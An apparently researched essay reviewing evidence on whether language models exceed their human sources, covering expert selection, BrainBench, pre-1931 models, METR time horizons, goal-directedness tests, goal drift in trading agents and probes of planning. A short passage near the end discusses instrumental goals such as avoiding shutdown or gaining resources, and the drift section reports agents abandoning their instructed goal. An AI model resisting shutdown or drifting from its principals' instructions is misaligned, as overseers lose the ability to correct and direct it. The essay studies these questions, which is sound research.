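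People who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, and then a majority vote can give the wrong answer. A model trained on their writing can still answer correctly if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about a point of law 90 per cent of the time, and five other people are each right 10 per cent of the time and otherwise repeat a popular myth. If all six write about it equally often, only 23 per cent of their statements are correct, and a model at low temperature repeats the myth. If each writes in proportion to how often they are right, 61 per cent of the statements are correct, and the model gives the lawyer's answer.

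For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that a model without any change of temperature can beat both only if

E[(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b)] > 0

where each share is the chance that the expert in question wrote the text on that topic, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes about it. The proof about chess assumed that every player was equally likely to have faced each position, so it doesn't apply here. If a lawyer writes only about law and a cryptographer only about ciphers, a perfect imitator of both knows both subjects at any temperature.

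In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas, gave each expert a different pattern of knowledge, and varied how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. It did better when experts kept more closely to what they knew. Selection therefore needs data from people who have different specialties and mostly stick to them.

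Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model has to say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. The researchers used a larger model for this test, Llama 3.2 with one billion weights. They showed it 80,000 combined facts that individual experts already knew, to teach it what such questions look like. It correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required facts from two experts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing a common answer of the right type.

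Varying the wording of the paragraphs raised this to 37 per cent. Letting the model write down the intermediate step, Galadron Abyss, raised it to more than 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert knows each half. The improvement also bears on Paul Christiano's question of whether a model's useful thinking happens in its internal computation or in the text it writes, since a good deal of it happened in the text here.

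They also explain why a network might learn to combine facts. Memorising combined facts takes one entry for each, while a general rule needs only a table of the single facts and a fixed amount of extra information. Once the training data contain enough combined facts, the rule is simpler, and a learner biased towards simple solutions will find it. But the experiment had more combined facts (80,000) than single facts (54,500), and the model still failed on most of the questions. Unless the fixed amount of extra information is very large, real networks seem to be much less biased towards simple solutions than the idealised learner.

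A model can outperform its best individual source by any of the three methods. A group of the same people could match the first two by voting, or by asking whoever knows the subject. Generalisation can produce an answer that no individual knew, but two experts who talked could have found it too. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover skill discovery, which is the part of the dispute that matters most to Steven Byrnes.

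### Predicting the results of experiments

Scientific experiments provide a test with answers that nobody knew in advance. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a set of 200 pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair is from a paper that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The other has the same background and methods, but a neuroscientist has changed the result, for example by writing that activity in a brain region decreases instead of increases. The task is to pick the real abstract.

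The researchers measured how well each model predicted the text of the two abstracts and counted the better-predicted one as its answer, without asking the model any questions. The models averaged 81.4 per cent. The 171 neuroscientists, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, averaged 63.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that item raised the human average to 66.2 per cent. Every model tested beat the human average, and those with seven billion weights did about as well as larger ones.

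Three checks together make it unlikely that the models beat the human experts because they had already read the papers. The researchers found signs of memorisation for the Gettysburg Address but not for the BrainBench abstracts. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have been online before the models' training. Finally, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items and all preprints, and it also beat the experts.

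The edits might also have left clues in the wording. When the models saw only the sentences containing the result, they did much worse, so they must have been using the rest of the abstract. This doesn't prove that they were predicting the result from the method, because the opening of an abstract sometimes contains hints about the findings. But the neuroscientists could read the same hints.

Models tuned for chat did worse than their base models, and the difference was statistically significant across six pairs. The researchers suspect that training a model for conversation interferes with scientific inference. Another explanation is that chat tuning changes how surprising different texts are to a model, which is what the test measured, so the chat models might have kept the knowledge but shown less of it on this test. Either way, the ability to beat the experts came from pretraining. Further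 training on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, again by predicting text, improved one model's accuracy by another 3 per cent.

The later paper *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backward also did very well on BrainBench. No person reasons through a paper from last word to first, so this ability probably doesn't come from copying the steps of human thought. It looks more like the tacit knowledge that Christiano expected models to pick up from reading far more than anyone could. In the original study, how hard an item was for models also correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people (0.15 on average, compared with 0.75 between models).

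The models beat the average neuroscientist by a wide margin, but the study doesn't report how well the neuroscientists would have done by voting. If nine people are each right 63.4 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about

80 per cent

of the time, which is close to the models' score. Real experts share many of their errors, so an actual vote would probably gain less. Still, this suggests that the models' advantage over one expert could be about the size of the advantage that a small committee would have. BrainBench also offers only two possible results, and choosing between them is much easier than thinking of the experiment.

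### Models that stop at a date in the past

A stricter test would be to train a model on everything people wrote before some date and see whether it can make a discovery that came later. If it could, it would have gone beyond all the people it learned from. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford quote a version of this test from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He asks whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

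Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't work, because it has already read about relativity. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompts even make modern models write convincingly in the style of the past. The alternative is to train a new model on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It proposes testing the model on later inventions such as the helicopter and the Turing machine, but reports no results from such a test.

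In a smaller test of whether models can go beyond their data, Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. All of their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but the model had 100 attempts and needed to change only one character, which is far easier than inventing the computer.

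These models are also weak in general, so we would learn little if they failed to discover relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. It scored 27.9 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four possible answers, so it barely beat guessing. The 1930 model scored 35.6 per cent, and a modern model with less than a third as many weights scored 51.6. Old text is scarcer, and the scanned copies are full of errors. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on raw scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions.

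A success would also be hard to trust, because a model that "discovered" the helicopter might have been trained on a description of it. Text from after the cutoff tends to get into the training data through wrong dates, modern introductions and footnotes. An earlier version of the 1930 model could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed, and the final version can give some details of the Second World War.

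Researchers check for this by measuring how much events from each year surprise a model. The 1930 model finds events more surprising after its cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found a similar rise for several historical models on a set of 2,344 events, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840, found a gradual increase that began before the cutoff, because the court chronicles that dominate the model's later training text end in 1820. Other models of older text also showed a rise, whether or not their data ended in 1840. These curves therefore mainly measure how much text about each year a model was trained on, and lower surprise at some later events doesn't necessarily mean the model predicted them.

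One project has come closer to testing whether a model can make a discovery. It gives GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, observations that the physics of the time couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model has to work out why that physics fails. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the project's description of one version, reports a score of 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. But that version had also been trained with supervised fine-tuning on physics and reinforcement learning on such contradictions, so the score doesn't show what a model can do after training only to predict old text. The developers also chose which observations to present, and knowing which anomalies matter was a large part of the original discovery.

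## Tests of how well models hold to a goal over many steps

Most of the comparisons with people test a model on one thing at a time, such as predicting a token, recalling a fact or choosing between two abstracts. Running a company, which is Steven Byrnes's example of an impressive achievement, takes thousands of actions, and the right action at each point depends on what has happened so far. Keeping this up, and changing course when something fails, is much of what consequentialist behaviour means. A model that loses track of its goal after ten minutes is far below human level at such work, even if it gives good answers to single questions.

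### Base models as planners

The first tests prompted base models without further training. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 and several other models a worked example of one household task, then the name of a different one, such as making breakfast. Each model then listed the steps, and ten people judged whether those steps would complete the task. Over 88 tasks, the judges approved 78 per cent of plans from the largest GPT-3 (175 billion weights), 70 per cent of plans written by people and 16 per cent of plans from the smallest GPT-2.

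GPT-3's lead over people is weak evidence that it plans better. Both figures have standard errors of about six points, and the human planners had to use a graphical interface with a fixed list of actions, while GPT-3 could write anything. This freedom also made its plans hard to use, and a household simulator could carry out only 8 per cent of them. A plan failed if it used words the simulator didn't recognise or skipped a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

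Huang and colleagues then added a program that replaced each step with the closest of 47,522 steps that the simulator allowed, before GPT-3 wrote the next one. With this program and a more relevant worked example, the simulator could carry out 73 per cent of the plans, although the judges now approved only 66 per cent. GPT-3 still received no information about the result of any step, so it couldn't have responded if the milk had run out. Its plans show that a base model can describe how people usually make breakfast, which imitation easily explains.

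In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM-540B, a Google base model with 540 billion weights, on tasks where it received feedback on its actions. They showed it one or two examples of people completing similar tasks. PaLM could write an action, such as going to a desk, and a program would return a description of what was there. It could also write a thought, such as a list of places where a lamp might be. A thought has no effect on the environment, but it stays in the context window and can affect later actions.

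One test used ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, where a task such as examining a paper under a desk lamp can take more than 50 steps. Another used WebShop, a mock shopping site with 1.18 million products, where the model has to buy something that fits a customer's description.

| Method | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, actions only | 45% | 30% |
| PaLM, thoughts and actions | 71% | 40% |
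| Best compared system trained on demonstrations | 37% | 29% |
| Expert people | – | 60% |

The ALFWorld figures are the best of several trials for each method. With thoughts, PaLM averaged 57 per cent over six prompts. Without thoughts, it often lost track of what it had found out. In one game it kept acting as if there were a pepper shaker in a sink when there wasn't.

In another game, PaLM failed because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. A person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, and PaLM then took different actions and completed the task. We would expect this if PaLM's actions depended on what it had written about the situation. But this is only one game, and PaLM may simply have followed the hints.

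*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the success of ReAct prompts to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test task. It reports that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms can worsen performance. On this account, the model is mostly completing a pattern. Yao and colleagues did control for the choice of examples. Their actions-only prompts used the same examples without the thoughts, and PaLM did much worse with them. The two results are compatible if PaLM needed a similar example to follow and could follow it better when it included thoughts.

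### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over a long task, as blunders do over a game of chess. Suppose that a model gets every step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p multiplied by itself t times, so the length H at which that chance falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at an 80% chance |
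|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a gain of less than one point, but it allows the model to complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relationship in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially.

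They then tested whether real models behave as the formula predicts. To separate carrying out a plan from making one, they gave the models the plan and all the necessary knowledge. Each model received a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. By the formula, a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake is about 95.5 per cent reliable per step. Qwen3-32B started out more reliable than that, so its reliability must have fallen along the way.

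Sinha and colleagues considered two possible reasons that models do worse in later turns: the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier mistakes. To tell them apart, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including the larger ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

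People usually get better at a repetitive task with practice, but a next-token predictor may get worse. Sinha and colleagues suggest that when the text so far is full of errors, the model continues it with more errors, as in the earlier example of the careless pupil's worksheet.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake in a run, because the text the model is reading contains no earlier mistakes. The growing length of that text is therefore a more likely cause of the failures within 15 turns. Self-conditioning matters more in tasks where the model can recover from a mistake, because it makes further mistakes more likely after the first.

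Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering didn't have this problem. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by reward may have made these models aim at the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. But the thinking versions also don't see their earlier reasoning, so they may treat each turn as a new problem. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't stop self-conditioning, which suggests that the training matters. Deleting the earlier turns reduced it without any training, which supports the second explanation.

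The experiment tests an unusually simple ability, since ordinary software can add thousands of numbers without error. Sinha and colleagues say that improving at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In a real task, a model also has to choose among many possible actions, and it can often undo a bad one.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer and more realistic tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

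| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute most of the rise to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. When a model recovers from a mistake, the assumption that one error ruins the task no longer holds. Such recovery is also the opposite of self-conditioning.

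The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The figures for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and o3 in the table come from the older set. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length, so the entry for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound. In June, METR published figures for the later GPT-5.6 Sol but described them as not robust.

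A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, not how long the model spends working. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in 12 hours. The tasks also have clear instructions and a checkable result, which running a company mostly lacks.

METR's figures allow another check of the formula. With a constant risk of error per minute, a model should have an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because

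ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50 per cent of the time at tasks that take a person 14.5 hours. If the risk of failure were constant at each step, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 4.7 hours, but METR's estimate for that success rate was 1 hour and 3 minutes. Success therefore falls much more gradually with task length than a constant risk would predict. A model of this kind fails at a fair number of two-hour tasks and succeeds at a fair number of 30-hour ones. The kind of task probably matters more than a constant risk of failure at each step.

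We also can't tell from the series how much of the growth came from fine-tuning. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were base models, and the later ones were all fine-tuned. The horizon grew fourfold in the 22 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, less than the almost ninefold growth that doubling every seven months would have produced. We might expect a jump there if fine-tuning had suddenly made long tasks possible. Growth may have accelerated from 2024, about when developers began using reinforcement learning at scale to train models to reason. That fits the view that reward matters more than imitation for long tasks, but pretraining and the programs around the models changed over the same years.

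### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may fail at a long task because it lacks some necessary ability, or because it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to measure the second. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

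GD = [R(model) − R(random)] / [R(full use) − R(random)]

R(model) is the model's average score on a task, R(random) is the average score from random actions, and R(full use) is the score the model should get if it used all its relevant abilities. A goal-directedness of 1 means the model uses those abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than random actions. A model with poor abilities can still reach 1 if it makes full use of them.

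The difficulty is finding R(full use). Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts, test the model on each part alone, and simulate what it would achieve on the whole task if it did every part as well as it did in those tests. In their first task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of one block. The researchers add its errors from that test to the true heights of the blocks and calculate how tall a tower it would build if it trusted those estimates.

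Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower that averages 15 cm, while the tallest two average 17. If the model's measuring ability should get it to 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2, then

GD = (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) ≈ 0.67.

The second task tests how much effort the model puts into thinking. The model is given the heights of the blocks and has to divide them into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In the third task, it also has to build the towers one action at a time. Each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the program has a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task is the same as the third, except that the model isn't given the heights, so it has to measure, plan and build.

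The researchers tested eight chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most of them didn't make full use of their abilities, even with five or fewer blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The clearest failure was that every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't, and its towers were worse than they needed to be.

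The same model behaved differently in another run. After measuring four blocks once each, it measured the two that seemed tallest three more times and ignored the other two. It then built the best possible tower. Which blocks it measured again depended on the first results and on which measurements could still change its decision, so a fixed habit of measuring everything twice would not produce this pattern. The run shows consequentialist behaviour on a very small scale, though an imitation of a sensible person measuring blocks would look the same.

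Long contexts don't fully explain the failures. When the researchers led three Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, the models usually did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

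Fine-tuning may cause some of this apparent laziness. Developers may train chat models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would discourage a model from measuring a block 20 times. The test measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model that follows these trained aims instead scores as less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues compare such models to people and animals, who also weigh their explicit goals against others, such as saving energy.

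The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the ranking was also similar in a test where a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the measure captures something fairly stable about a model. But all the tests used blocks, and Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks in many settings. They also left out models trained to think before answering, because these models kept making up the environment's replies.

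A high score doesn't show how a model chooses its actions, because a model with a fixed habit of measuring every block ten times would also score high. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with simply counting measurements, since a weak model can get stuck in a loop and keep measuring because it has just written the same command.

### Goal drift

A model may also start out pursuing the right goal and gradually abandon it. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift tested this with agents, which are models that act through a program over many turns. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. Its instructions set one goal, while other messages pressed it to pursue a conflicting one. Several agents drifted, which the report attributed mainly to pattern-matching, as the models tended to repeat the kinds of actions already in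 their context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the test was too easy to measure its weaknesses.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. In the main version, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the agent to maximise profit. News items and messages from stakeholders urge it to reduce emissions, which it can do only by buying less profitable shares. Drift at any moment is

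0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that serve the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

An agent with three quarters of its budget in profitable shares and one quarter in green ones has a drift of 0.25. Because drift depends only on current holdings, an agent can bring it back to zero by selling its green shares and buying profitable ones.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the goal, while all the newer models held to it apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had a newer model continue the run with the same instructions and the full history. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it did the task from the start. Models that reason before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal.

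This resembles self-conditioning, except that the models continue a bad strategy rather than repeat arithmetic errors. An agent that chose actions by their results would sell the green shares regardless of who had bought them. The standard models behaved more as if they were continuing a story in which the fund manager had become an environmentalist.

In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions at first and then switch to profit when it passed a specified threshold. GPT-4o-mini worked through the first stage and ten steps of the second before another model took over. When the first stage lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the other models recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the green shares they already held.

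Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini did poorly at first, but it kept to the goal once the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its entire budget, including the shares it already held. Other models improved little or not at all.

Obedience to the system prompt also predicted drift poorly. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, and Qwen3-235B did so next most often. Yet Qwen3-235B was one of the models that easily inherited drift. The Gemini models and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user instead, but they did better than Qwen3-235B in several drift tests.

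Menon and colleagues ran only ten trials for each trading experiment, and the results often varied a lot between trials. They also tested a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to treat insured patients first. Messages and deaths among the critically ill put pressure on it to treat the sickest first instead. Their preliminary results suggest that the effect of an inherited history depends strongly on the setting. An agent that departs from its instructions in the emergency room may be acting on values it acquired in fine-tuning, so the measure of drift may include moral objections as well as loss of focus.

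*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift from the goal levelled off in conversations over many turns, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered the level. The study describes drift as a process in which new deviations and a pull back toward the goal eventually balance. To illustrate, suppose each turn adds 0.03 to the drift and removes a tenth of what has built up. The drift then settles at 0.03/0.1, or 0.3. If reminders increase the share removed to three tenths, it settles at 0.1. Under the formula for compounding errors, by contrast, a long enough task is almost certain to fail.

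### The same model before and after fine-tuning

The models in the tests of goal-directedness and drift had all been fine-tuned, so those tests can't show what pretraining alone provides. For simpler abilities, researchers have directly compared models with and without fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights on demonstrations of household tasks. The share of its plans that a simulator could carry out rose from 26 to 66 per cent. Approval by judges rose from 49 to 65 per cent, though this gain is uncertain because there were only ten judges.

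Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using 3,000 runs that a prompted model had produced. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method they tried on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. Although the fine-tuning was supervised, the researchers had kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, so the models were imitating text selected by its results rather than purely imitating people.

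Sinha and colleagues provide a striking but less clear comparison for training by reward. They measured how many numbers models could add in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't manage four steps. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the formula, 2,176 steps at 80 per cent means about 99.99 per cent reliability per step. But R1 could write out its working and V3 could not, so the difference combines the effects of the training and the extra text. Ordinary models also managed many more steps when allowed to reason in writing.

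A model could make these gains in reliability without acquiring a goal of its own. Many people worry more about instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, which would help with almost any other aim. Evidence of these is hard to interpret in a base model. If it continues a story in which an AI begs not to be switched off, the wish to survive may belong to the character, like the tenant's aims in the letters to the landlord. We could test this with a story about the engineer who has to switch the AI off. If the engineer does the job competently, the wish probably belonged to the character. We would have some reason to attribute it to the model if the switch kept failing in stories of every kind.

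One practical version of this test is to give a model another model's history. The standard models that drifted when given GPT-4o-mini's history behaved as we would expect if they were continuing whichever character they found in the text. GPT-5.1 resisted the drift, but this doesn't show that it had a goal of its own. It took its goal from the prompt, and when Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt partway through a run, replacing profit with lower emissions, it switched immediately. Fine-tuning seems to have made it better at taking its goal from the instructions when the rest of the text suggests a different one.

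Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit after the edit. They may not have detected the change, which nothing in the conversation announced, or they may have given more weight to their own earlier actions than to the new instructions. The version of Sonnet that thinks before acting did switch. The goal always changed from profit to emissions, so the test can't distinguish a tendency to stick with the first goal from a trained preference for profit. Starting with emissions and switching to profit would help separate the two, because a preference for profit should make a model quick to abandon the green shares, while a tendency to stick with the first goal should make it keep them.

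## Signs of planning inside the network

A plan may look the same whether a model worked it out or imitated its training text, so some researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token. If a model selects a later word or action in advance, its activations should contain a trace of the choice, and altering that trace should change what the model does before it reaches that word or action.

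### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's activations. Suppose they record the activations at the end of the first line of 1,000 couplets and train a probe to predict the word that will end the second line. If it predicts well on new couplets, the activations contain information about the coming rhyme, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the model has no need to plan. A large enough probe may also compute an answer that the model never computed.

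In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations while it is running and see whether its output changes. They may copy in activations from a run on another prompt (patching) or add a vector that pushes the model toward some outcome (steering). If the output changes as predicted, the information in those activations can affect what the model does. That information may not normally have this effect, however, because a strong intervention can put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

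Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word, and also to choose earlier words that prepare for it. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already have a representation of "Austin", which later causes it to write "Austin". But the model would have written "is" first even without that representation, so this doesn't count as planning.

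### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote that his hunger was a powerful habit.

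They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" to a sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70 per cent of the time. The model had originally continued one poem about moonlight with a peaceful night, but with "rabbit" added, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of a lone white rabbit. It had changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit the new ending, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

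Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model, which outsiders can't check. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in 14 open models and found that a probe at the line break predicted the rhyme better in larger models. They then took pairs of opening lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and patched activations from the second into a run on the first. The table shows how often the model then rhymed with the last word of the second line.

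| Model | Patching at the last word | Patching at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The other models seem to use the word "fright" directly when they produce a rhyme. Patching at "fright" is much like changing the word in the prompt, so success there is weak evidence of planning. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, but steering on a larger set gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

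Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models and tested whether the words in a couplet's second line prepare for its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining text, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". The model could no longer use the first line to choose a rhyme. All the models still returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have been leading toward it. Lines that a model wrote while steered toward a new rhyme led toward that rhyme about as well.

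Hanna and Ameisen got a different result with Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion weights. In the larger ones, steering produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it didn't make that rhyme easier to reach. The two results are compatible if most of the preparation happens in the last few words. In the 14-billion-weight model, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that were active just before short phrases such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues also found that the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward mostly affect words near the end of the line.

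Evidence for planning one word ahead is stronger. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". The largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested usually got this right, while the smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing features for the coming noun made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many mistakes. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that answer when choosing the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

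### Information that happens to be useful later

Much of what probes find has a simpler explanation than planning. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why activations might predict later tokens. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something now because it will be needed later. The other, simpler reason is what they call breadcrumbs, in which what the network computes for the next token happens to be useful for later ones too. In a cake recipe, for example, a feature for baking may help a model predict "flour" now and "oven" two lines later, without any preparation for "oven".

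To separate the two, they trained networks without rewarding the computation at each position for helping with later tokens. This should worsen the predictions of a model that depends on pre-caching. The results for GPT-2 suggested very little pre-caching, though it mattered more in larger models. Pre-caching is a modest form of planning in the service of prediction, one of the five routes to goal-directed behaviour.

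*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports more evidence for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than features that helped predict the next token directly. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequency. So we shouldn't take a probe's ability to predict a few tokens ahead in ordinary prose as a sign of planning.

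The breadcrumbs hypothesis, that features computed to predict the current token also happen to help with later ones, does not explain the carrot couplet well. A "rabbit" feature helps in choosing the words "like a starving" only if the line is already set to end in "rabbit".

### Planning before fine-tuning

The Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments were all fine-tuned, as was Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find out what pretraining provides, Nainani, Watts and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They counted a feature as planning if it encoded a later token and suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token between the two, and removed the later token altogether.

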